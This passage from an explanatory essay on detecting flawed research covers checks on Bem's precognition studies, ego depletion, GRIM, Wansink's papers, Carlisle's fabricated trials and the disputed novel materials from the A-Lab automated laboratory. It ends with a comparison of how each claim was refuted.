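| 8. Recalling words before practising them | 100 | 0.19 | Yes | 60% |
| 9. The same, with more practice | 50 | 0.42 | Yes | 38% |

The percentages add up to about 6.5 expected successes, and Bem reported nine. If the tests were independent, the chance of nine or more would be about 7.5 per cent. Gregory Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, published this kind of analysis in 2012, using a more exact formula for small samples, and got 5.8 per cent. He treats any figure below 10 per cent as a sign of bias, according to Research Practices in Psychology's *Excess Success*. In *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, Francis argued in 2013 that a set of experiments can replicate too well, so Bem's many successes don't necessarily make his case stronger.

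Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who began a similar analysis in 2011, reached a much more extreme figure. *Why most Multiple-Study Articles are False* calculates the probability that a set of studies would have produced more failures than were reported. For Bem's studies that probability was 99.97 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 3 in 10,000 of getting results as good as his. Schimmack estimated power differently from Francis, who counted only the main tests, and also included Bem's predictions about personality, such as that people who seek stimulation would do better.

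Bem had come close to making this argument himself. He cited a study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked psychologists how likely a significant result was to hold up in a smaller second sample. The typical answer was 85 per cent, but the correct answer was about 48 per cent. He also quoted the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's warning that researchers expect too many significant results even when an effect is real. Bem used these points to explain why replications of his work might fail, but they apply equally to his own nine successes in ten tests.

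The table also shows that the experiment with the most participants failed and the one with the fewest had the largest effect. James Alcock calculated in 2011 that sample size and effect size had a correlation of −0.91 across the experiments. This could happen if a researcher kept checking the results and stopped as soon as they became significant, since a lucky start would end an experiment early. It could also happen if Bem guessed correctly which experiments needed more people. He had reason to expect a larger effect in the ninth, because he had added an extra practice exercise.

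### Objections to the test

The calculation above assumes that precognition has the same strength in every experiment. If it instead uses the power implied by each test's own reported effect, the chance of nine or more successes rises to about 11 per cent, just above Francis's cutoff. These individual estimates are unreliable, and selecting successful studies would inflate them, so the higher figure doesn't rule out bias in Bem's results. But whether the results fall below the cutoff depends on which assumption the checker chooses. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos, who described a test of this kind in 2007, had warned that it can mistake real differences between studies for bias.

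The test can also miss bias. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) describes simulations by Joachim Vandekerckhove and colleagues of a field in which journals published only significant results. Excluding the sets of studies that failed the test removed almost no studies and left the average effect as inflated as before. Critics also choose which papers to test. Big Think notes that the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn asked whether the published accusations of bias were themselves a biased sample, since nobody writes an article about a paper that passed.

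Francis later applied the test systematically to articles with at least four experiments in the journal Psychological Science between 2009 and 2012, as Research Practices in Psychology describes. *The Frequency of Excess Success for Articles in Psychological Science* (2014) reports that 36 of the 44 articles he could test, or 82 per cent, failed. Simonsohn's complaint about hand-picked targets does not apply to this survey, and the result is strong evidence of a problem with the literature. But such a high failure rate makes the test less useful for judging any one claim. A research agent could have run it on the day Bem's article appeared, because the method was already in print, but most other articles of this kind would have failed too. The result would not have shown whether Bem had left out failed experiments, analysed his data flexibly or been lucky.

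### Bem's data files and the replications

Bem shared his raw data, so others could check it. *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, reports that eight of the ten tests were already significant after the first 50 participants. Among participants 51 to 100, none of the nine remaining tests was significant. If the effect had been a steady 0.19, each group of 50 would have had a 38 per cent chance of a significant result. Eight or more significant results in the first groups would then happen about once in 110 times, and none in the second groups about once in 75.

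Schimmack thinks Bem dropped experiments that began badly and continued those that began well. Even if there is no effect, some experiments will start with a run of lucky guesses. Adding participants dilutes that lead, but the total can still be significant at 100 participants. Bem had already admitted part of this in a 2017 interview with Pocket, which Schimmack cites. He said that he used to abandon experiments that were going nowhere and restart them with changes, and that he had not kept close track of which ones he had discarded. He denied being dishonest. Schimmack's account fits the data well, but it is a reconstruction. When he combined the results for participants 51 to 100, they still leaned in Bem's favour, although Schimmack thought they were too similar to one another to be an unselected sample.

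Other researchers had begun repeating the experiments much earlier. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran the two word-recall experiments seven times with 3,289 people. They chose these because a defender could not blame a failure on the choice of pictures. They set their target sample sizes in advance and did not look at the data until collection ended. Across all the replications they could find, including their own, the average effect was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an online record of replications of Bem's work, lists seven failures and one mixed result.

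The most careful test was the Transparent Psi Project, which repeated the curtain experiment. Fifteen researchers who favoured Bem's interpretation and fourteen who opposed it agreed on the method beforehand, and Bem took part. The organisers published the analysis plan in advance and posted each guess to a public website as it came in, so nobody could drop a session unnoticed. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) tested 2,115 people at ten laboratories and reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* that 49.89 per cent of guesses were correct in 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. Bem's 53.1 per cent came from 1,560 trials, which is about 48 more correct guesses than chance would give.

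Kekecs and colleagues would very probably have detected a true success rate of 51 per cent or more, but might have missed one of 50.2 per cent. They concluded that Bem's result in this experiment was probably an artefact, but did not claim to have disproved every form of precognition.

An even larger replication shows that chance can mislead researchers who take precautions. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, first found 49.48 per cent correct guesses, slightly below chance. They predicted that a second study would also fall below chance, and it did, with a statistically significant 49.65 per cent in 127,000 trials. But a third study, with 217,800 trials, gave 50.07 per cent. The researchers thought the second result was most likely a false positive.

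The journal has not retracted Bem's article. According to Replication Index, Shinobu Kitayama, then its editor, declined a later request to retract it, arguing that the practices in question had been widespread in social psychology and had not clearly broken the rules.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion was harder to suspect than precognition because it sounds like common sense. The idea is that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes while ignoring a plate of chocolate and biscuits. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while others who had been allowed the sweets lasted about 19.

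One popular theory held that the limited supply was blood glucose. Schimmack applied his index to a 2007 article by Matthew Gailliot and colleagues that reported nine studies supporting the theory. All nine produced significant results, although they had only 359 participants between them and four had fewer than 20. The index was above 99 per cent, and Schimmack concluded that Bem's evidence for precognition was statistically more credible than the article's evidence for the glucose theory. A 2009 study of 180 people had already replicated one of the article's findings but not several others, including the correlation between glucose and self-control.

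There was far more evidence to examine for ego depletion as a whole. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the results of 198 earlier tests and found an average *d* of 0.62, a fairly large effect for psychology. But this average would be too high if failed experiments had gone unpublished. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough tried to correct for this in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (2014).

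One of their methods uses the fact that small studies need larger effects to reach significance. Suppose ego depletion does not exist and journals publish only significant results in its favour. In an experiment with 25 participants in two groups, the standard error of *d*, its typical chance variation, is about 0.4. The measured effect must be about twice that, or 0.8, to be significant. With 100 participants, the standard error is about 0.2, and an effect of 0.4 is enough. If the published results fall just above these thresholds, the small studies will report effects of about 0.8 and the larger ones about 0.4.

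The correction fits a straight line to the published results,

*d* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × SE,

where SE is the standard error. The constant *b*<sub>0</sub> is the effect that the line predicts for an infinitely large study, which would have no chance variation. In the example the line has a slope of (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.4 − 0.2) = 2, so

*b*<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0,

which is the right answer. This is the precision-effect test, or PET.

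PET tends to overcorrect when an effect is real, so statisticians also use a version called PEESE, which replaces SE with its square. For the same two points, PEESE gives a slope of 0.4/0.12, or about 3.3, and an effect of about 0.27. That is large enough to be worth studying, whereas PET's estimate was zero. A common rule is to use PEESE only if PET finds an effect that differs significantly from zero.

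Carter and McCullough's real data showed much the same pattern. PET gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero, and PEESE gave about 0.25. They concluded that the effect might not exist and urged researchers to test it directly before elaborating the theory. Critics replied that small studies can report larger effects for legitimate reasons. A researcher with a very demanding task, for example, might expect a strong effect and recruit fewer people. A checker who has only the published averages cannot easily tell whether the small studies report larger effects for this reason or because failed studies went unpublished.

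Two years later, a direct test supported the doubts. Hagger, whose meta-analysis had found the large effect, led 23 laboratories in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016). They preregistered the study by filing their plan before collecting data. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key whenever they saw the letter e. One group had to hold back if the e was close to another vowel, which was supposed to use up self-control. Among 2,141 participants, the average effect on a second task was 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

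Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete participants, because they had not first formed a habit to resist. Vohs then led a test in 36 laboratories using two other procedures. In 2021 she and her colleagues reported a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 among 3,531 people. That same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues found a small but significant effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories. These results leave room for a weak effect under some conditions, but they are hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.62.

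A research agent that applied PET in 2014 would therefore have been right to doubt the large effect. It could not have determined whether there was a small effect, and specialists still disagree about that after three multi-laboratory projects.

### When corrections for bias go wrong

Ego depletion is only one case, and a correction that always gave an answer near zero would have done equally well on it. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (2020), Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared effect estimates for 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects, and the meta-analytic estimates were on average almost three times as large as the replication estimates.

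Kvarven and colleagues then applied three methods of correcting the meta-analyses, including PET-PEESE, but none substantially improved the agreement with the replications. This suggests that the true size of an effect is hard to work out from the literature alone. A checker could divide every published average by three and be roughly right overall, but would be badly wrong about many individual effects.

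The comparison assumes that the replications are the better guide. A replication usually tests a single procedure, which may be a weak one, whereas a meta-analysis combines many. Molly Lewis and colleagues argued in 2022 that the gap was still unexplained. Fifteen pairs are also a small sample, and researchers tend to organise large replications of effects that people already doubt.

Bem and several colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in a meta-analysis also titled *Feeling the Future*. The average effect was only 0.09 but highly significant, and seven of eight statistical tests found no sign that selective reporting had compromised the evidence. One method, p-curve, estimates the true effect from how far the significant results fall below the 5 per cent threshold. It gave 0.20, close to Bem's original figure. An agent that trusted these tests would have concluded that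 precognition was real. According to Kekecs and colleagues, the meta-analysis included 14 studies of the curtain experiment, with an average effect of 0.14. Their own project had more than twice as many participants as those 14 combined and found no effect.

Such methods detect patterns that particular forms of bias leave behind. If many researchers drop unpromising experiments early, as Bem did, the remaining results may not form the pattern that a given test is designed to detect. Large-scale replication projects and forecasts are other ways to judge how often published effects replicate, but they need evidence from outside the papers.

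### Averages that cannot exist

Some errors require no assumptions about missing studies. Suppose that 28 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. To get an average of 5.19, that total would have to be about 28 × 5.19 = 145.32. The nearest possibilities are

145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and

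146/28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21.

If a paper reports an average of 5.19 from 28 whole-number answers, either the average or the number of answers is wrong, because no 28 whole numbers have that average. Nick Brown and James Heathers named this check GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", in *The GRIM Test* (2017).

The check works best on small samples. With 28 participants, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a random misprint has a 72 per cent chance of producing an impossible average. With 100 or more participants, every two-decimal average can occur and the check cannot detect errors. It also loses power when a paper averages several answers from each person, because 28 people answering five questions give 140 whole numbers.

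An impossible average often has an innocent cause. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, giving an average of 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. The average would then be correct, and the mistake would be not reporting the missing answer. A reader can prove that the printed numbers are inconsistent, but usually needs the raw data to find out which one is wrong and whether it matters.

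Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported results they could test this way. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections.

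The test detected misprints very well where anyone could check it. The 12 data sets that never arrived might have included more innocent explanations, or worse problems. A wrong digit in one average may not affect an article's conclusion, so finding an error in half of the testable articles does not mean that half of the findings were false.

### The pizza papers

A large cluster of such errors is harder to dismiss. In November 2016 Brian Wansink, a prominent researcher on eating habits at Cornell, wrote a blog post praising a visiting graduate student. He had given her data from a failed study at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet and encouraged her to look for something to salvage. She produced several papers. Wansink meant the story as advice on hard work, but many readers recognised the approach as a way to produce false positives, since someone who tries enough comparisons will eventually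 find a significant one.

*Statistical heartburn* (2017), by Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown, then examined four of the papers and found about 150 inconsistencies using only the published statistics. Some were impossible averages of the kind that GRIM detects. The number of diners in each group differed within and between papers, although the papers described the same study. Some tests had more degrees of freedom than there were participants, although in tests of this kind that number has to be smaller than the sample. Many test results did not match the averages and standard deviations printed beside them.

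Recalculation let the three critics locate specific errors without visiting the restaurant or seeing a data file. But for some statistics, so many numbers conflicted that the critics could not tell which were wrong. They showed that the papers were unreliable, but not whether cheaper pizza makes people enjoy their meal less, as one paper claimed.

Critics later found problems in more of Wansink's work. In 2018 a Cornell investigation concluded that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and failing to preserve research results properly. Wansink denied fraud and resigned. Journals eventually retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

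One of Wansink's papers claimed that children were more likely to choose an apple if it had a sticker of the Sesame Street character Elmo on it. The paper described the children as 8 to 11 years old, but Wansink later acknowledged that they had been 3 to 5. GRIM could not have caught that mistake, because the children's ages can't be inferred from how many of them took an apple.

### Summary tables and patient records

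John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, measured how much more a checker can find with access to the underlying records. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. These were medical trials, not psychology experiments, but they had the same kind of summary tables. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet with each patient's data. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he considered it fatally flawed.

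| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Trials in which he found false data | Trials he called zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary data only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Individual patient data as well | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

Not all of this enormous difference comes from the spreadsheets. The journal asked for patient data from some trials because they looked suspicious, and later from all trials from certain countries, so the 153 trials probably contained more false data to begin with. Carlisle also made the judgements himself, and he knew which kind of data he was looking at.

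Even so, many of the problems he found would have been almost impossible to see in a summary. In some spreadsheets, the same sequences of values appeared for different patients. Someone who invents half of a trial by copying the other half can still calculate the averages correctly, and those averages will pass GRIM.

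## New materials claimed by an automated laboratory, 2023

The developers of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, published graphs of their X-ray measurements and a structure file for each material they said it had made. This gave critics more detail than Carlisle had from summary tables, but less than he had from spreadsheets. Within six weeks, chemists had used those files to argue that none of the materials was new.

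*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature on 29 November 2023, made the original claim that the A-Lab, a set of robots and specialised programs, had produced 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 attempted, in 355 experiments over 17 days. The researchers obtained two more by treating failed samples by hand, for a total of 43. Unlike most research agents, the A-Lab can do its own chemistry.

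### How the A-Lab chose, made and identified compounds

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The researchers took compounds marked "theoretical", meaning the Materials Project had not matched them to an entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of about 200,000 known structures. They kept those that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. To exclude known materials, a program removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. The researchers chose 58 that they could make from readily available powders, and believed that nobody had made 52 of them before.

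For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five combinations of starting powders, and another chose the temperature. One robot arm weighed and mixed the powders, and a second loaded them into a furnace, which held them at full temperature for four hours. A third ground up the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. If software estimated from the scan that the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe.

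The identification relied entirely on X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction, so its atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect from successive layers reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy

λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument plots the strength of the reflected X-rays against 2θ, which gives a row of peaks. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its components overlap.

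Chemists interpret the graph using a procedure called Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure, calculate its pattern, and adjust details such as the cell size until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match shows that the structure is consistent with the data, but another structure might fit equally well.

In the A-Lab, a neural network identified the likely compounds and a second program carried out the refinement. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained the second program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The program was designed to minimize the difference between the measured and calculated curves in few steps. It could not distinguish a leftover peak caused by a trivial impurity from one that meant the whole structure was wrong.

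### Four kinds of error

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on the social network X within days of publication. Leslie Schoop, a solid-state chemist at Princeton University, then offered to work with him on a full reanalysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). They and their co-authors published it in PRX Energy as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

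Leeman and colleagues worked from the published graphs and structure files. Their digitising software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so they recovered the measured curve by adding the plotted difference to the calculated curve. The recovered data were poorer than the originals. Leeman and colleagues then ran new refinements with the same software package the A-Lab had used, but did not claim that their fits were the best possible.

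They examined all 43 compounds and counted errors in the 36 that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes. In the other seven, the target made up less than half of the product. Only one of the 36 had no errors, and many had more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | What a checker needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated curve fits the data very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | The published graph |
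| The structure file differs from the predicted structure | 8 | The structure file and the Materials Project |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Earlier literature, the predicted structure and the graph |
| The compound is already in the ICSD | 3 | The formula and the ICSD |

The most common error involves disorder. Many crystals are disordered, meaning that two kinds of metal atom are distributed at random over one regular set of positions. Standard energy calculations need a definite atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. It may mark the ordered version of a compound "theoretical" even though chemists made the disordered version decades ago. A search for theoretical compounds will therefore pick up ordered versions of many old materials. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this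 had happened with about two thirds of the claimed successes.

Five of the 43 compounds, for example, were oxides of lead, antimony and one other metal. A group led by Cascales had reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. The A-Lab group wrote one as Sn<sub>2</sub>Sb<sub>2</sub>Pb<sub>4</sub>O<sub>13</sub>, which is the older literature's Pb<sub>2</sub>SnSbO<sub>6.5</sub> multiplied by two. The materials are closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

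Tin and antimony differ by only one electron, so X-rays can barely distinguish them. The A-Lab's graph for this compound could not show whether the atoms were ordered. Leeman and colleagues argued that if a known material explains the data, there is no reason to infer a new one. This is a fair demand of anyone who claims a discovery, but it does not prove that the sample was disordered. A 1983 study of two related families of phosphates used neutrons, which can distinguish metals that X-rays can barely tell apart, and found a slight ordering.

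### One compound step by step

The case is stronger when ordering would have produced a visible peak. Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, was one of the two compounds the researchers completed by hand. It has the same basic structure as table salt, with metal atoms at the corners of a cube and the centres of its faces, and oxygen atoms between them. In the predicted version, nickel occupies the corners and magnesium the face centres.

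Consider the layers of atoms parallel to one face of the cube. In the predicted crystal, a layer with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternates with a layer whose only metal is magnesium. At the angle where X-rays from matching layers reinforce one another, those from the layers halfway between are exactly out of step and subtract. The oxygen atoms cancel, so the combined wave has strength

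*F* = (*f*<sub>Ni</sub> + *f*<sub>Mg</sub>) − 2*f*<sub>Mg</sub> = *f*<sub>Ni</sub> − *f*<sub>Mg</sub>,

where *f* is how strongly each kind of atom scatters. Nickel has 16 more electrons than magnesium, so *F* is not zero and there should be a peak. In a disordered crystal every layer has the same average mixture, and the waves cancel completely.

The unit cell in the A-Lab's file is 0.4203 nanometres across. For X-rays from a standard copper source, with a wavelength of 0.1541 nanometres, the extra peak should appear at

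2θ = 2 arcsin(0.1541 / (2 × 0.4203)) ≈ 21.1°.

Leeman and colleagues found no peak there in the published graph. They also found that the structure file contained a disordered crystal, although the paper named the ordered one as the target. The A-Lab group had stated in its methods section that it sometimes switched to a disordered structure when the ordered one fitted badly, but it still counted the result as a new compound.

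The size of the unit cell gives a clue to what the sample was. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the cell shrinks roughly in step with the share of nickel, from 0.4214 nanometres for pure magnesium oxide to 0.41718 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value therefore implies a nickel share of

(0.4214 − 0.4203) / (0.4214 − 0.4172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the 25 per cent in Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>. The powders had combined in the intended proportions, but into a disordered mixture of a well-known kind. The A-Lab group's own supplement now cites a 1992 paper whose authors made most of the series, from 6 to 86 per cent nickel.

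A reader can find this error using a graph, a file and some older papers. The error does not mean that ordered Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> is impossible, and Leeman and colleagues thought a different recipe might produce it.

### What the critics accepted

Leeman and colleagues agreed that the A-Lab had probably made three of its 58 target compounds (5 per cent) as predicted, but found the X-ray evidence convincing for only one, CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>. Other scientists had already reported all three, so by their count the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

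The three compounds are better evidence for the predictions than that total suggests. Mineralogists described CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> as a natural mineral in a paper that appeared after the A-Lab group had submitted its own, so no literature search could have found it when the group chose its targets. Its discovery in nature supports the calculation that it would be stable.

### The reply and the 2026 correction

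Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. That would not have answered the objection about disorder, because an ordered compound and its disordered version contain the same elements in the same proportions.

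Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, saying they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped the word "novel" from the paper's title, which became *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They also removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They then refined the original X-ray patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. For the other four, the X-ray data were not enough to distinguish the target from known materials. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the official success rate fell from 71 to 63 per cent.

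In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues also list earlier reports of the target or a closely related material for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. The original paper had described 52 of 58 targets as having no earlier synthesis reports. The new list uses a broader standard, since it includes disordered versions and slightly different compositions, but a chemist would want to check for those before calling a material new.

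The A-Lab obtained 38 of the 44 targets with an earlier report but only 4 of the 13 without one, counting the four uncertain compounds and the two that people finished by hand. Leeman and colleagues had disputed the evidence for all 4 of the targets obtained without an earlier report. The fits for three were too poor to support any conclusion, and the fourth should have almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the A-Lab did best with materials that chemists had already made in some form.

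The two groups still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues accept a disordered version if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure, because calculations cannot represent a fraction of an atom and researchers who screen materials by computer commonly do the same. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Both groups agree that the atoms in the Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> sample are disordered, so the sample is a success only by Szymanski and colleagues' standard.

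Some of the dispute is about what was in the samples. For Ba<sub>2</sub>ZrSnO<sub>6</sub>, Leeman and colleagues could explain the pattern with two leftover starting powders and two known compounds. The disordered version of the target made up only 21 per cent of their fit, well short of the A-Lab's requirement of more than half. In the corrected paper, the A-Lab team concedes that many samples contain prominent by-products, but maintains that the target is needed to explain the pattern from every confirmed success.

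### What needed new samples

Critics could refute the claim of novelty from the literature alone. The formulas and predicted structures were enough to find the older disordered compounds, if the searcher knew to look for them and recognised a formula written differently. A research agent with access to the ICSD could have run that search on the day the paper appeared. To show that a particular sample matched the older compound better than the predicted one, critics also needed the graphs and structure files.

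Some questions needed new measurements. Ordered MgV<sub>4</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>14</sub> should produce a telltale peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Distinguishing metals with similar numbers of electrons would require neutrons or another technique. Leeman and colleagues mention only one check with new samples, in which Yamamoto and colleagues found that the atomic layers of Ba<sub>6</sub>Na<sub>2</sub>Ta<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>O<sub>17</sub> stack differently from the prediction. The 2026 reanalysis used the original patterns, so it could not resolve such questions.

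The criticism came quickly, but it required specialists. Nature had accepted the paper almost five months after submission, and its reviewers had let the claim of novelty through. Palgrave, who had decades of experience in X-ray crystallography, saw problems within days of publication. He, Schoop and their colleagues posted a preprint of their reanalysis, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), on 8 January, 40 days after the A-Lab paper came out, but the correction took just over two years.

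## What each refutation needed, compared

Critics refuted the A-Lab's claim of novelty without making or measuring anything, because whether something is new depends on earlier publications, which anyone can look up. Readers made less progress against the other claims, which were about rays, liquids, atomic nuclei and people. The table lists the first published step of each kind and the method of checking it relied on.

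| Claim | First published ground for doubt | First located error | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays, 1903 | July 1903: Blondlot's instruments registered nothing. *Reading check* | November 1903 (in English, February 1904): Lummer explained the brightening by the rods and cones of the eye. *Literature check* | September 1904: Wood tested the observers. *New experiment* |
| Polywater, 1962 | April 1969: Pethica warned that the samples were too small to exclude an impure solution. *Reading check* | By 1970: analyses found salts in American samples and organic compounds in Soviet ones. *New experiment* | 1970 to 1973: clean apparatus produced no polywater, and heavy water left the spectrum unchanged. *New experiments* |
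| Cold fusion, radiation, 1989 | April 1989: the paper reported far too few neutrons for its heat. *Recalculation* | May 1989: Petrasso's group found the printed gamma-ray peak too narrow. *Literature check, with some new measurements* | 1989 to 1990: detectors in other laboratories, and then beside the Utah cells, found nothing. *New experiments* |
| Cold fusion, heat, 1989 | April 1989: no known reaction fitted. *Recalculation* | None in the Utah cells | 1989: Caltech, MIT and Harwell found no excess heat, which convinced most specialists. *New experiments* |
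| Bem's precognition, 2011 | 2011: Wagenmakers objected that Bem had mixed exploring with testing. *Reading check* | 2018: Schimmack found signs that Bem had dropped experiments that began badly, a probable error. *Raw-data check* | 2012 to 2023: large replications found no effect. *New experiments* |
| Ego depletion as a large effect, 1998 | 2014: Carter and McCullough corrected the average for missing studies. *Recalculation* | None | 2016 and 2021: multi-laboratory projects found at most a small effect. *New experiments* |
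| Wansink's pizza papers | November 2016: his blog post described searching a failed study for results. *Reading check* | 2017: critics found about 150 inconsistencies. *Recalculation* | 2018: Cornell found misconduct in his research. *Raw-data check* |
| A-Lab's new materials, 2023 | Within days: Palgrave questioned the X-ray fits. *Reading check* | January 2024: critics matched most of the materials to known compounds. *Literature check and recalculation* | January 2026: the A-Lab group dropped the word "novel". *Literature check* |

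For N-rays, cold fusion, precognition and the A-Lab, grounds for doubt were published within about four months of the claim. For polywater they took seven years to appear, although critics could have started sooner, since the awkward results with acetone dated from 1962. For ego depletion they took sixteen years. The method that showed its average effect was inflated compares small studies with large ones, so it only works once there are plenty of both.

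Readers identified a specific error in half of the cases in the table, sometimes with the help of a few measurements. They settled the question from published material alone in only one case, the A-Lab's. This count probably understates what reading can catch, because all of these failures became well known. A claim that a journal's referee refutes with one calculation never becomes famous.

These findings usually had plenty of doubters. According to Distillations, sceptics of anomalous water far outnumbered believers before Lippincott's spectra appeared in June 1969. Pethica's warning about impurities had already drawn a reply by then. According to Penny, a team that included Lippincott announced on 24 May that the liquid was "not the result of casual contamination". The team had measurements while the critics had only a suspicion, and the team's view prevailed for about a year. Science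 News' *By the sweat of their brow* (1971) reported that the doubters gained ground as supporters kept failing to make convincingly large amounts of the liquid.

### Why some errors were easier to find

A claim is easiest for a reader to check when it implies a number, as with the neutrons from cold fusion, the missing X-ray peak of the A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide and the spacing of Blondlot's fringes. Bem's claim of precognition implied no such number, so his critics had to examine the statistics of his experiments.

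Such a calculation tests only the part of the claim it concerns. The shortage of neutrons ruled out ordinary fusion within days but left the heat unexplained. The calculation also requires that somebody has made the relevant measurement. The polymer theory of polywater made a clear prediction about heavy water, but nobody could check it until a chemist made polywater from heavy water.

Identifying the mistake depended more on how much the authors had published. The A-Lab's structure files and Wansink's tables gave critics enough information to do so. Fleischmann and Pons left out their cells' temperatures and voltages, and nobody has established why the cells seemed hot. Critics needed Bem's data files before they could suggest what had gone wrong.

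It also mattered where the artefact was. Lummer could explain from Germany what people saw in Nancy because eyes work in much the same way everywhere, but contamination varies from one laboratory to the next. In September 1969 a chemical physicist suggested to Physics Today that silicates had got into the polywater, and added that the clean spectra proved little because it is hard to obtain spectra of amorphous substances. This was a good guess about the kind of error, but silicates were the wrong substance for the samples that Rousseau and Porto analysed. There was also little material to analyse. Time estimated in 1970 that all the polywater in the world's laboratories would hardly fill a vodka glass.

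### True discoveries that looked false

The main objection to relying on such checks is that they would also reject some true discoveries. Christopher Cooper made this point about Langmuir's symptoms in a March 1990 letter in Physics Today's *Second Opinions on Pathological Science*. He said critics could have called every controversial experiment he could think of pathological, right or wrong, if they stretched the symptoms as far as Langmuir had.

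Cooper thought the only symptom useful by itself was an effect that does not grow with its cause. But even that symptom fits Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's 1911 discovery of superconductivity, because further cooling cannot reduce a metal's electrical resistance once it reaches zero. Cooper accepted that several symptoms together should raise serious doubts. He wanted them to prompt a closer look at an experiment, and feared that people would use them to avoid looking closely.

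In a later example, from 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM in Zurich reported signs of superconductivity in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper at around 30 degrees above absolute zero. A literature check would have counted against them. According to Physics Today, nobody had raised the record temperature since 1973, and researchers had given up trying to raise it in the leading family of materials.

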